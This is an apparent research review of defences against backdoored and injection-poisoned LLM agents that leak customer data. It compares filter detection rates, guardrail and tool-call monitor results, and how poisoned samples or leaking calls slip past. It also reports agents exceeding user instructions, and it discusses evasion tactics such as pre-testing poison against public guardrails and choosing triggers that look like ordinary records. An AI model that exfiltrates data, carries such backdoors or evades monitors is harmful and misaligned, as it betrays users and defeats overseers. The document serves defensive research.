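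That doesn't explain why it detected only 9.7% on τ-bench, where the injected text was just as blunt. Length alone probably isn't the reason, since AprielGuard detected 98% of attacks in its developers' test of documents with up to 32,000 tokens. The position of the text may matter more. A web sample is a single step, with the poisoned page right before the action, while the shop's injected text is in a tool result partway through a conversation. If the guardrail checked only the last messages, it would have missed that text. Boisvert and colleagues don't explain the gap.

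The paper argues that Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected nothing because the injected text "effectively jailbreaks" them, so the instruction meant for the teacher also misleads the model that checks the trace. As evidence, it notes that both guardrails did better on directly poisoned data.

The idea is plausible because a guardrail that is a language model can respond to instructions in the text it judges. OpenAI tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard in a chat setting, where a user message tried to make it say a forbidden phrase. The 20-billion-parameter version resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI built it from.

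But the drop Boisvert and colleagues cite is tiny. On WebArena, Qwen3Guard went from 0.99% to zero and Granite Guardian from 0.11% to zero. On τ-bench, both were already at zero. The two datasets also differ in more than the injected text. The simpler explanation is that these guardrails didn't detect the attack in either form. Running them on the same traces with and without the attacker's instruction would distinguish between the two explanations.

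### What is left after filtering

A filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned trace, because a backdoor needs a minimum number of them. If N poisoned samples enter the dataset and the filter detects a share d of them, the number left is:

```
R = N × (1 − d)
```

Filtering with AprielGuard would leave 30.7% of the 1,242 poisoned web samples, or about 381. Boisvert and colleagues report 372, which would correspond to a detection rate of 70%. On τ-bench, filtering with GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave about 158 of 200.

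In the shop, the remaining 158 samples are clearly too many, since 100 were enough to plant the leak. The web result is less certain. Boisvert and colleagues compare the remaining 381 samples with 225, the smallest number that had any effect, but it took 454 for the attack to work almost every time. They tested nothing in between, so 381 could produce an occasional leak or a nearly constant one.

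Combining the filters would help only a little. Even if AprielGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard never flagged the same poisoned sample, using both would leave about 139 poisoned samples in the shop data and 299 in the website data.

To keep the remainder below a number T, the detection rate has to satisfy:

```
d > 1 − T/N
```

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples before filtering (N) | Remainder (T) | Attack success with T samples | Detection rate that leaves T |
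|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 200 | 100 | 97.13% | 50% |
| τ-bench | 200 | 80 | 1.02% | 60% |
| τ-bench | 200 | 40 | 0% | 80% |
| WebArena | 1,242 | 454 | 99.1% | 63.4% |
| WebArena | 1,242 | 225 | Above 0% | 81.9% |

AprielGuard's 69.3% on WebArena is therefore enough to reduce the attacker's poisoned data below the amount known to work almost every time, but not below the smallest amount known to have an effect.

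These rates assume that the attacker's supply of samples is fixed. An attacker who can add more needs to plant T/(1 − d) samples to get T through, where d is the fraction the filter detects. Getting 454 samples past AprielGuard on WebArena would take 1,479, only 19% more than the experiment produced. Getting 100 shop conversations past a filter that detects 99% would take 10,000, or two and a half times the size of the clean dataset. Such a filter would stop a small data vendor but perhaps not someone who controls many websites that the teacher visits. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* similarly concludes that filters for text collected from the web need near-perfect detection.

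The detection rate may not stay fixed either. Anyone can download these guardrails, so an attacker can run them on poisoned data before supplying it.

The calculation also applies thresholds that Boisvert and colleagues measured with direct poisoning to remainders from environment poisoning. The thresholds for environment poisoning could be lower, because the student models sometimes obeyed the injected text even before training. Boisvert and colleagues did not fine-tune an agent on the filtered data, which would have resolved this question.

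### Deleting conversations or reading them

The result also depends on what the developer does with the flags. Suppose the shop deletes every conversation in which GPT-OSS-Safeguard flags anything. If the model flags poisoned conversations as often as clean ones, about half of each would be deleted. That would leave roughly 1,900 of the 3,800 clean conversations and roughly 99 poisoned ones, which is still about as many as the attack needs.

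If the shop cuts only the flagged turns, most of the poisoned data stays, and the clean conversations lose the messages in which customers identify themselves. An agent trained on these conversations would have fewer examples of this step, which the shop's rules require.

A developer who reads some of the flagged samples can do much better than the filter alone. On WebArena, AprielGuard flagged about 861 poisoned samples and almost no clean ones. In the flagged samples, the developer would see the same instruction to AI agents, followed by the same kind of call. A text search for that instruction would then find the 381 poisoned samples that AprielGuard missed. This works only because every poisoned page contained the same text, but in this experiment it made the filter more useful than the number of missed samples suggests.

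AprielGuard flagged about 19 poisoned conversations from the compromised environment and some 247 clean ones, so a reviewer at the shop would have to read 14 conversations to find each poisoned one. That is still far less work than reading all 4,000. With 100 directly poisoned conversations among 4,000 clean ones, only about four of the 256 flagged conversations would be poisoned. The reviewer would also have to recognise the leak, which is easier when the call names an unfamiliar server than when it uses an approved connector. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard would give the reviewer only false alarms.

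### Filters built for agent traces

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, from May 2026, describes safety screening for agent data collection as an urgent need and effective defences as an open problem. Of the four models, AprielGuard is the closest to a purpose-built filter because its developers trained it on agent workflows. But they designed it to detect manipulation and unsafe content, and its results on directly poisoned traces suggest that it rarely detects a leak when no attacker's instruction accompanies it.

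A different approach is to check whether the parts of a trace are consistent with each other. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ReAgent, a defence that checks whether each action matches the reasoning the agent wrote before it. ReAgent also has the agent reconstruct the user's instruction from that reasoning and compares the result with the real instruction. Li and colleagues report that this works against several backdoor attacks.

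ReAgent is designed to protect a running agent, but a recorded trace contains much of the information it uses: the request, the actions and often the reasoning. In a directly poisoned shop conversation, the customer asks about her order and the agent sends her record to another server, though nothing she says calls for it. Environment poisoning could be harder to catch by comparing the agent's reasoning with its action, because a teacher model that obeys an injected notice may write that it has to contact the server to continue, so the two agree. Comparing the action with the user's request would be more reliable in that case, because the user never asked the agent to contact the server.

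A filter could also check only the recorded tool calls, not the surrounding text. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small classifier that caught every leaking call as their agent made it, and a developer could run the same kind of check on training data. The check can take longer on recordings than on a live agent, and a false alarm removes one training example instead of interrupting a customer's order.

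## Guardrail models watching a running agent

Some poisoned traces will get past a filter on the training data, so a developer may also run a guardrail model alongside the finished agent. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, an open-source package from Meta. In the simulated shop, a heavily poisoned 7B agent leaked data every time with either guardrail running. On the websites, the guardrails reduced attack success from 100% to about 94–95%.

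### What the guardrails checked

At each step, the guardrail checked what the agent had just observed and the action it chose next. A flag on either one ended the task. The guardrail could therefore stop a leak by flagging either the text that contained the trigger or the call that would cause the leak. But a false alarm also ended the task, leaving the customer without her refund.

LlamaFirewall is a set of separate scanners, and developers choose which ones to run on which messages, according to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*. Granite Guardian works similarly, with criteria instead of scanners. The table lists the scanners and criteria that Boisvert and colleagues switched on, with descriptions based on Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* and IBM's definitions.

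| Guardrail | Filter | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, in user messages and in outside content such as web pages |
| LlamaFirewall | Code Shield | Security flaws in program code that the model writes |
| LlamaFirewall | Hidden ASCII | Characters that don't show on the screen |
| Granite Guardian | Jailbreak | Deliberate manipulation of an AI to get harmful output |
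| Granite Guardian | Harm | Content that is harmful in general |
| Granite Guardian | Unethical behaviour | Actions that violate moral or legal standards |
| Granite Guardian | Harm engagement | Going along with a harmful or unethical request |

Sending a customer's card details to a stranger fits the definition of unethical behaviour, but only if Granite Guardian classifies the call as theft. None of the three LlamaFirewall scanners specifically checks for data leaks.

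### What happened to the leaks

The main results are for 7B Qwen agents that Boisvert and colleagues had trained on directly poisoned traces.

| Agent | Attack success, no guardrail | With LlamaFirewall | With Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 50% poison | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Websites, 25% poison | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |

LlamaFirewall did no better in the shop when less of the agents' training data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the 7B agent leaked in 99.7% of tasks with or without LlamaFirewall, and the 3B agent leaked in 47.0% without it and 48.6% with it.

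On the websites, the percentages correspond to 310 and 314 leaks in 330 runs. In the other 20 and 16 runs, the guardrails may have recognised the attack, or they may have ended the task for an unrelated reason before the agent reached the leak. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with Granite Guardian's earlier results, because it had flagged almost nothing in the web training data, poisoned or clean. Boisvert and colleagues don't report what triggered the guardrails.

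The guardrails did little damage to ordinary work. LlamaFirewall's false alarms affected between 0.3% and 3.2% of shop tasks, depending on the agent. Task success changed by more than that, but in both directions. With LlamaFirewall running, the cleanly trained 3B agent dropped from 36.8% to 32.2%, while the most heavily poisoned 7B agent rose from 39.1% to 41.2%. LlamaFirewall can only end tasks, so it can't make an agent more successful, and differences of a few points are mostly variation between runs.

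### The one visible reduction

LlamaFirewall made a clear difference in only one test, where Boisvert and colleagues gave the shop agents τ-bench's airline tasks. It reduced the share of tasks in which the most heavily poisoned 3B agent leaked from 54.6% to 36.8%.

| Poison in the shop data | 3B, no guardrail | 3B, LlamaFirewall | 7B, no guardrail | 7B, LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
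| 25% | 36.8% | 24.8% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 98.1% | 99.1% |

The published margins of error are consistent with 59 leaks in 108 runs without the guardrail and 39 in 106 with it. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the runs repeat the same tasks, so they aren't fully independent, and this is the largest gap among a dozen comparisons. The leak rate also fell, though by less, for the 3B agent with 25% poisoned data, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

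It seems unlikely that LlamaFirewall caused the drop by detecting the backdoor. It would have had to stop about a third of the 3B agent's leaks. A scanner that recognised the trigger text should have stopped both agents, but the 7B agent, which had the same trigger and the same airline tasks, leaked slightly more often with the guardrail on. The remaining explanations are chance or something in the output of the 3B agent, which was generally the less reliable of the two. The number of triggered tasks that LlamaFirewall ended would settle the question, but Boisvert and colleagues don't report it. Even if the guardrail caused the whole drop, the 3B agent still leaked in more than a third of tasks.

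### The missing scanner

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a package of three guardrails: Prompt Guard 2, Code Shield and an auditor that checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it has stopped working towards the user's goal. The paper describes the auditor as "still experimental". According to *AlignmentCheck*, Meta's documentation for the auditor, it goes through the whole trace and compares the agent's actions with the user's stated objective.

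Boisvert and colleagues do not list AlignmentCheck among the filters they switched on, although Meta designed it for a very similar kind of theft. One example in Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* is a travel agent that receives an instruction to send a customer's passport scans and card details to an outside server. Meta lists AlignmentCheck as the only scanner that covers this risk. In a longer example, Prompt Guard 2 can drop the page containing the instruction, and AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent if Prompt Guard 2 misses it.

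The test therefore left out the LlamaFirewall layer most likely to detect the leak, so it can't show how well the full package would have done. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Cybersecurity for Agents*, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Those attacks tried to redirect an agent through its input. No published result here covers an agent whose own weights contain the attack.

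Boisvert and colleagues don't explain why they left out AlignmentCheck, but they describe their run-time guardrails as lightweight, whereas AlignmentCheck uses a large language model (Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests) to review the agent's work. It also needs a key for an outside service, and the basic example in Meta's instructions runs only Prompt Guard. A busy developer could easily end up with a configuration much like the one tested.

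Granite Guardian also has two options that nobody has tried on these agents. One checks whether a tool call contains errors, given the user's query and the available tools. IBM built it to catch mistakes such as a wrong argument, but it might also flag a call unrelated to the query. The other is a custom criterion, which could forbid sending customer records to unknown addresses. Boisvert and colleagues did not run AprielGuard on a live agent either, although it was the only guardrail with a strong result on the training data.

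### A filter on what comes back

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, from April 2026, tests two other open-source packages, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, against an attack that Zhang and Pei call Back-Reveal. Their agents, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, sent stored user data to the attacker's server on at least 94% of triggered requests, disguising the transfer as a search.

Zhang and Pei placed the two packages between the search results and the agent, as many developers do. There, with default settings, the packages inspect the returned text but not the outgoing request, so the user's data has already been sent before either package can detect a problem.

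The published rates for these filters therefore measure the share of the attacker's replies that reached the agent, not leaks. The replies matter because they can steer the conversation towards further disclosures. Blocking every reply would have stopped the steering, but not the leak that came before it. With either package running, about 99% of replies containing only relevant information got through. In the full attack, 86.7% got through with NeMo Guardrails and 81.2% with LLM Guard.

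The experiment did not test how well either package would perform if a developer used it to check outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei conclude that defences must work where the agent calls its tools. The attack also depends on an agent that can both read stored user data and contact arbitrary servers, a design that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes as realistic but avoidable.

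### Why the leak gets past

The guardrails' position explains the Back-Reveal result, but not the result in the shop, where the guardrails received both the trigger and the leaking call. A single conversation shows what that input looked like.

The experiments show that the guardrails miss the trigger in the customer's record. The trigger is a line of administrative text that contains no request, which may leave Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for jailbreaks and injections, with little to detect. This explanation is an inference, but a test on ordinary shop data makes it plausible. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for τ-bench's tasks and collected 1,533 harmless results. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them at its default threshold, so a trigger that looks like the rest of a customer record should pass too. A trigger based on the year, as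 in *SilentCall*, gives the classifier even less to flag.

Next, the agent calls a tool that sends the record to an outside server. The developer gave it that tool. The call is correctly formed and contains no code for Code Shield to inspect and no abusive or violent language. Boisvert and colleagues set up the experiment this way, and the 100% attack success rate shows that no filter flagged the call. They did not try a more blatant call, so it isn't known how obvious a theft would have to be before Granite Guardian flagged it.

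The call is harmful because the customer never asked for it. Boisvert and colleagues blame the failure on guardrails that analyse inputs and outputs in isolation. This is an inference, because they did not give one guardrail the same call with and without the customer's request. Two other papers offer some indirect support. In tests for *StepGuard* (2026), guardrails built to judge content generally struggled on agent safety benchmarks, particularly where the verdict depended on tool use and several steps of context. *ToolSafe* (2026) similarly describes common guardrail models as limited to moderating static content. But isolation may not fully explain the failure on the websites, where general language models used as judges did much better than in the shop.

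An input filter, however good, can't find the attacker's instruction either, because training put it in the weights and no prompt contains it. Experiments support this well. In *SilentCall*, the control models received the same dates as the backdoored ones and never leaked, so the date alone can't have carried the instruction.

### When there was an instruction to find

Boisvert and colleagues report that the guardrails were also ineffective after environment poisoning, which doesn't fit this explanation. The trigger in that case was the injected instruction itself, so Prompt Guard 2 should have been well suited to detecting it.

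These guardrails missed an ordinary prompt injection in this case, so a neutral trigger is not the only reason they fail. Liu gives an idea of how often such misses happen. Besides the harmless results, Liu made 584 malicious ones by adding attack instructions to product names in the shop's catalogue. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 57.9% of them. The default threshold produced no false alarms, so it is stricter and would have caught at most that share. On AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents, the same model caught 69.4% of injections made with three standard attack templates.

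Meta's own figure is much higher. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate, but on a private dataset. Liu found that a detector's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its success on another, and attributes this to detectors working best on inputs similar in form to their training data. For the same reason, 57.9% is only a rough guide to how much of the injected text in the shop and on the websites Prompt Guard 2 would detect.

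These numbers also show why the run-time experiment needed a case in which the guardrails are known to succeed. Boisvert and colleagues did not show that the same filters, in the same shop, stop a familiar injection against a clean agent. Without that comparison, the failure on the neutral trigger could partly reflect a general weakness on tool results rather than one specific to backdoors.

### What the guardrails were for

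None of the guardrails' makers promised to detect backdoors. Prompt Guard 2 looks for attacks in the input, Code Shield for insecure code, and the four Granite Guardian criteria mostly for harmful content. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a final layer of defence, so they assume that other layers come before it. LlamaFirewall seems to help against the attacks it was built for. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attacks on agents in AgentDojo succeeded 1.7% of the time with LlamaFirewall running and 17.6% without it.

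The tests also used largely untuned guardrails. Zhang and Pei kept the default settings, while Boisvert and colleagues used basic filters and report no tuning for the shop or the websites. A developer who knew the agent's tools could get better results, for instance by using LlamaFirewall's customisable scanners to search the agent's output for secrets or other fixed patterns.

A better detector would help where the attacker's instruction is in the text. The best one in Liu's test, a model trained on agent-style inputs, caught all 584 malicious results at a 1% false positive rate. It would have a good chance of catching the injected notices from the poisoned environment. If an input filter were made more sensitive to catch the line of administrative text, it would mostly flag other administrative text.

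## Monitors that judge each tool call against the user's request

In the shop, the guardrails never checked whether the customer had asked for her record to be sent to an outside server. A tool-call monitor can check this before the call runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that caught every leak in a test of 10,007 tool calls and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the harmless ones. Boisvert and colleagues used GPT-5 models as judges, with detection ranging from perfect on one benchmark to none on another.

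### Danger and permission

Pallakonda and colleagues distinguish whether a tool call is dangerous in itself from whether the user's request warrants it. A monitor can judge danger from the call alone, but it needs the conversation to judge whether the request warrants the call.

A monitor that considers only whether a call looks dangerous would block one that deletes all of a customer's saved addresses, even if she had asked the shop to clear her account. It would allow a call that sends her address to a courier's server, which looks routine, even if she had only asked about a refund. A monitor that checks every call against the conversation could get both right, but it would need a language model to read the conversation each time, which is slow.

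### A fast classifier and a slower judge

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that uses a small model to judge whether a tool call is dangerous and a larger one to judge whether it fits the user's request. The small model is a version of DistilBERT, a text classifier with 66 million parameters. It reads only the tool's name and arguments, and grades the call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds.

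If the grade is critical, a general-purpose language model reads the conversation so far and the proposed call, then judges whether the call is warranted. Its prompt defines a warranted call as one that directly serves the user's explicit request or is a proportionate step towards it. The monitor blocks the call if the model judges it unwarranted or gives an unreadable answer.

To train the classifier, the team had a large language model write and grade 11,671 tool calls. Most were shell commands, and the rest handled files or sent email. Under the grading rules, a call was "critical" only if it was a known form of attack, such as stealing credentials or contacting an attacker's server. None of the training calls contained the leak used in the test, but that leak uploads credentials to outside storage, so it belongs to a category the classifier had learned to recognise.

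The 3,181 leaks and 6,826 harmless calls in the test came from the conversations used to train the backdoored agents. The monitor therefore judged recorded calls and did not intervene in a running agent.

| Configuration | Detection rate | False positive rate | Calls sent to the judge | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0% | 4 ms |
| Judge (Qwen3.5 2B) reads warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
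| Judge (Qwen3.5 2B) reads critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Judge (GPT-5 nano) reads critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Judge (Qwen3.5 0.8B) reads critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the third configuration, whose judge model anyone can download. The classifier alone would block about one in six harmless calls. Some of these false alarms were clear mistakes about read-only commands. Others involved risky operations that a user might well have requested, such as scheduling a job or deleting files.

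The monitor blocks a call only if the classifier and the judge both object, so its rates are products. The classifier flagged 1,116 harmless calls, and the judge upheld about 118 of those flags, or 10.6%:

```
False positive rate = 16.35% × 10.6% = 1.73%
Detection rate      = 100% × 100%    = 100%
```

Adding a judge can therefore reduce false alarms but cannot catch a leak that the classifier missed. The smallest judge made detection slightly worse because it cleared two leaks that the classifier had flagged.

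Almost a third of the test calls were leaks, which inflates the share sent to the judge. On harmless traffic, the classifier would send only 16.35% of calls to the judge. The 2B judge takes about 1.2 seconds per call, so the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds. But the user would wait over a second whenever a call went to the judge.

### One leak, 3,181 times

Every malicious call in the test carried the same payload, so the 100% result measures only how consistently the monitor catches that one leak. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give no confidence interval for the result.

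The limit is especially severe for the classifier, whose input doesn't include the conversation. It received essentially the same input 3,181 times and gave it the same 0.9969 probability of being critical each time, so these detections are in effect one success. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the false positive rate to 5% without missing any leaks, but a threshold of 0.999 would have missed all of them. No threshold could separate the leaks from the harmless calls perfectly, because one harmless call scored higher than the leaks.

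The same leak appeared in thousands of different conversations, which made the test more varied for the judge. The harmless calls also varied, so the false positive rates are more informative than the detection rates, at least for software work.

Sending only critical calls to the judge looks best here because the tests used a single payload and the classifier graded every leak critical. A different backdoor might email a customer's record through the company's own mail tool. If the classifier graded that call "warning", the recommended monitor would let it through without consulting the judge. Sending warnings to the judge as well might catch it, but that configuration has a 4.45% false positive rate. If the classifier graded the call "safe", neither configuration would catch it. No experiment has measured how often this would happen.

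### How the judges went wrong

Both leaks that the smallest judge missed occurred in conversations about cloud storage credentials. Each leaking call used the same tools as the user's task, so the judge treated it as a reasonable step. In one case, it did not distinguish reading the credentials locally from sending them elsewhere. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that appears when users are discussing the data to be stolen. Qwen3.5 2B and GPT-5 nano blocked both calls.

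When Pallakonda and colleagues ran each judge on all 10,007 calls without the classifier, the two Qwen models had similar false positive rates, 7.4% for the 2B model and 6.4% for the 0.8B model. But only about 14% of the harmless calls blocked by at least one model were blocked by both. The 2B model blocked legitimate privileged work, such as logging in to a software registry, while the 0.8B model blocked harmless commands that seemed irrelevant to the task.

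This suggests that the 2B judge partly repeated the classifier's assessment of danger. Its prompt encouraged this by listing external destinations and credentials among the signs of an unwarranted call. The perfect detection rate therefore doesn't prove that the model understood what the user had authorised. A leak with none of the listed signs would be a better test.

The judge's accuracy also depends on its temperature setting. All the reported results use a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next word. In an earlier run at 1.0, the default in the software that ran the judge, detection was lower, at 73%, and false positives were higher, at 29%. The judge's explanations were also unreliable. In one case, the 2B model correctly blocked a call but cited a destination that did not appear in it.

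### GPT-5 as a judge

Boisvert and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5 as judges of backdoored agents.

| Judge | WebArena detection rate | WebArena false positive rate | τ-bench detection rate | τ-bench false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.09% | 0% | 87.50% | 59.32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.19% |
| GPT-5 | 29.09% | 0% | 23.08% | 34.29% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on WebArena, but on τ-bench it missed every leak and flagged 89% of the harmless items. GPT-5 nano caught most leaks on both benchmarks, but its false positive rate would make it unusable on τ-bench. The largest model missed most leaks on both.

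The τ-bench rates are probably based on few leaks. Boisvert and colleagues don't give the counts, but their protocol lists 25 airline tasks, run three times each, for this test. If each of the 75 runs counted once, the false positive rate of 59.32% is only possible with 35 false alarms in 59 runs without leaks. That leaves 16 runs with leaks, of which GPT-5 nano would have caught 14. With so few leaks, differences between models could be partly due to chance.

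Boisvert and colleagues conclude from the gap between the benchmarks that context is critically important. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the judges' instructions also differed between the benchmarks.

The WebArena prompt listed five things to look for, including "exfiltration attempts" (attempts to send data out). The τ-bench prompt listed only three: jailbreaks or prompt injections, harmful instructions or malicious commands, and insecure code. The judges on WebArena were therefore told to look for the kind of attack the agents carried out, while those on τ-bench had to fit it into a broader category. Neither prompt told the judges to check whether the user's request warranted the action.

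The prompt's wording doesn't explain the high false positive rates on τ-bench, where it gave the judges fewer reasons to object. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5 caught 29% of leaks on WebArena when GPT-5 mini caught all of them with the same prompt. The judges gave a risk score between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocked anything above a threshold. GPT-5 may have detected more leaks but scored them too low for the monitor to block. Boisvert and colleagues don't report the scores or the threshold.

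The benchmarks also differ in how much a leak stands out. An agent on WebArena mostly clicks, types and scrolls. Boisvert and colleagues also let it make API calls, which the leak uses, so a rule that flagged every API call might have done as well as GPT-5 mini. On τ-bench, ordinary work consists of tool calls that contain names, addresses and payment details. Running both benchmarks with the same prompt, with and without the earlier conversation, would show how much each factor matters.

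Pallakonda and colleagues also used GPT-5 nano as one of their judges. Without the classifier, it caught every leak in their tests with a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 59.32% on τ-bench. The prompt that defined a warranted call may have helped, but the tasks and payloads also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Guard models built for agent actions

Several groups have trained guard models for agents. The most relevant is TS-Guard, which *ToolSafe* introduces along with a benchmark of individual tool calls. Before each call runs, TS-Guard reads the user's request and the history, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with equal weight on the three judgements.

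One part of the benchmark consists of 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, in which injected text tries to divert an agent from a harmless request. The user never asked for the unsafe calls, just as a user wouldn't have asked for calls triggered by a backdoor. The table shows the published detection rates, with false positive rates calculated from the published accuracy and the numbers of safe and unsafe calls.

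| Model | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Guard for agents | 89% | 7% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | Guard for agents | 97% | 54% |
| Safiron | Guard for agents | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen3Guard | Content guardrail | 2% | 1% |

Qwen3Guard again missed nearly every unsafe call. GPT-4o caught them all but also flagged most of the safe calls. According to *ToolSafe*, several models flag whatever the agent does next simply because injected text is present. TS-Guard avoids most of these false alarms, and its training data did not include AgentDojo.

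*ToolSafe* mentions backdoors but reports tests only on malicious requests and prompt injections, so its result is hard to apply to backdoored agents. When a backdoored agent leaks data, the user's request is harmless and the history may contain no attack, so two of TS-Guard's three judgements would give no warning. TS-Guard would have to recognise the call as unsafe from the call itself and its mismatch with the request. Running it on the SilentCall conversations would show whether it can.

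A warning also leads to different results when the agent is backdoored. Stopping the task at the first warning interrupts legitimate work, so *ToolSafe* proposes returning the guard's explanation to the agent and letting it choose another action. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised the share of completed tasks from 26.9% to 42.8%. Using TS-Guard inside LlamaFirewall, which stops the task, cut attack success to 1.0% but lowered the share of completed tasks to 20.8%.

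A backdoored agent might not respond as well to an explanation, because the trigger remains in the conversation and the agent's training favours the leak whenever it is present. The agent could repeat the call, so the monitor should check every retry and eventually involve a person. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes such a design, in which guardrails check whether each proposed call is correct and necessary. They can pass it, block it or send back a correction, and they alert a person if the agent runs out of retries.

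Other guards judge the whole trace instead. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a model that reviews everything an agent did and identifies the source of the risk. This could help a company investigate a suspected leak, but a review of a completed trace comes too late to prevent the leak.

### A monitor in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that already works at scale in the company's programming agent, where it replaces the prompts for users to approve each command. Like the monitor for the SilentCall agents, it has a quick stage and a slower one, but both stages use the same language model and receive the user's messages. The quick stage can therefore flag a harmless-looking call that the user didn't request.

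The quick stage answers yes or no, and the model reasons at length only about calls that the quick stage flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, adding the longer reasoning reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of harmful actions missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions.

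Those 1,000 attempts are better evidence about the variety of leaks than the single SilentCall payload, because they included web requests, uploads of code to untrusted places and credentials hidden in addresses. But Anthropic reports no test on an agent with a trained-in backdoor.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorised it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the shop, a customer who says "send my details to the courier" has authorised one transfer to one company, but a monitor could mistake this for permission to send them elsewhere.

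The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a call approved, and it removes the results because they may contain injected instructions. When both were included, the monitor missed more actions that exceeded the user's instructions. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

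This complicates the call by Boisvert and colleagues for defences that consider the full interaction. A monitor needs the user's request, but more context isn't always better. Some decisions also require tool results. If the customer never states her address, the monitor needs the database record to check whether the agent is about to send a parcel to the right place.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads anything. It also never approves sending code or secrets to an external party, whether or not the user has permitted it, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This fixed rule suits a programming tool, but a shop that sends addresses to couriers every day would need a list of approved recipients.

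Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks inserted into real programming sessions. Apollo shared some of these attacks with Anthropic. After the monitor was improved using them, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw.

Human approval is not a strong alternative. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, which suggests repeated approvals make people less attentive.

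### Asking the agent to check itself

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent, their consistency check, on backdoored agents, which few developers of agent defences have done. They poisoned half of the training data for agents that ran an operating system, managed a database or shopped online. Some of these agents showed the harmful behaviour only in their actions, while others also mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before acting.

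| Task | Attacks missed, harmful action only | Attacks missed, harmful reasoning and action | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Online shop | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

The ranges cover agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one comparison, asking for an explanation with each verdict reduced false positives from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

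ReAgent checks the agent's actions against its reasoning at every step, so it could stop a call that the reasoning doesn't support. But it checks the reasoning against the user's request only after the task is finished. If a backdoored agent writes a plausible reason for contacting a server, ReAgent can report the leak only after it happens. The only harmful actions in the experiments were deletions and biased purchases, so the results don't show how well ReAgent would detect data theft.

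ReAgent also uses the backdoored model as its own judge. Li and colleagues assume that the model can still accurately analyse its own behaviour, and their results suggest that it often can. A separate judge is safer, because an attacker who controls the agent's training could also train the agent to approve its own leaks.

Even a good monitor has trouble detecting a harmful action that fits the user's request. One of the shopping agents always chose the same brand when a customer asked for sneakers. The purchase matched the request, so only a comparison with an unbiased agent would reveal the problem. A data leak can also appear to fit the request if the attacker replaces the recipient of a transfer the user asked for, so the monitor has to check the destination as well as the purpose of the call.

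## Auditing a fine-tuned model before it is deployed

A tool-call monitor can stop a leak only when the agent attempts it, whereas an audit looks for the backdoor before the agent is deployed. Some audits examine only the weights, while others run the model on test inputs. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, so most audits look for traces that the backdoor leaves even when the trigger is absent.

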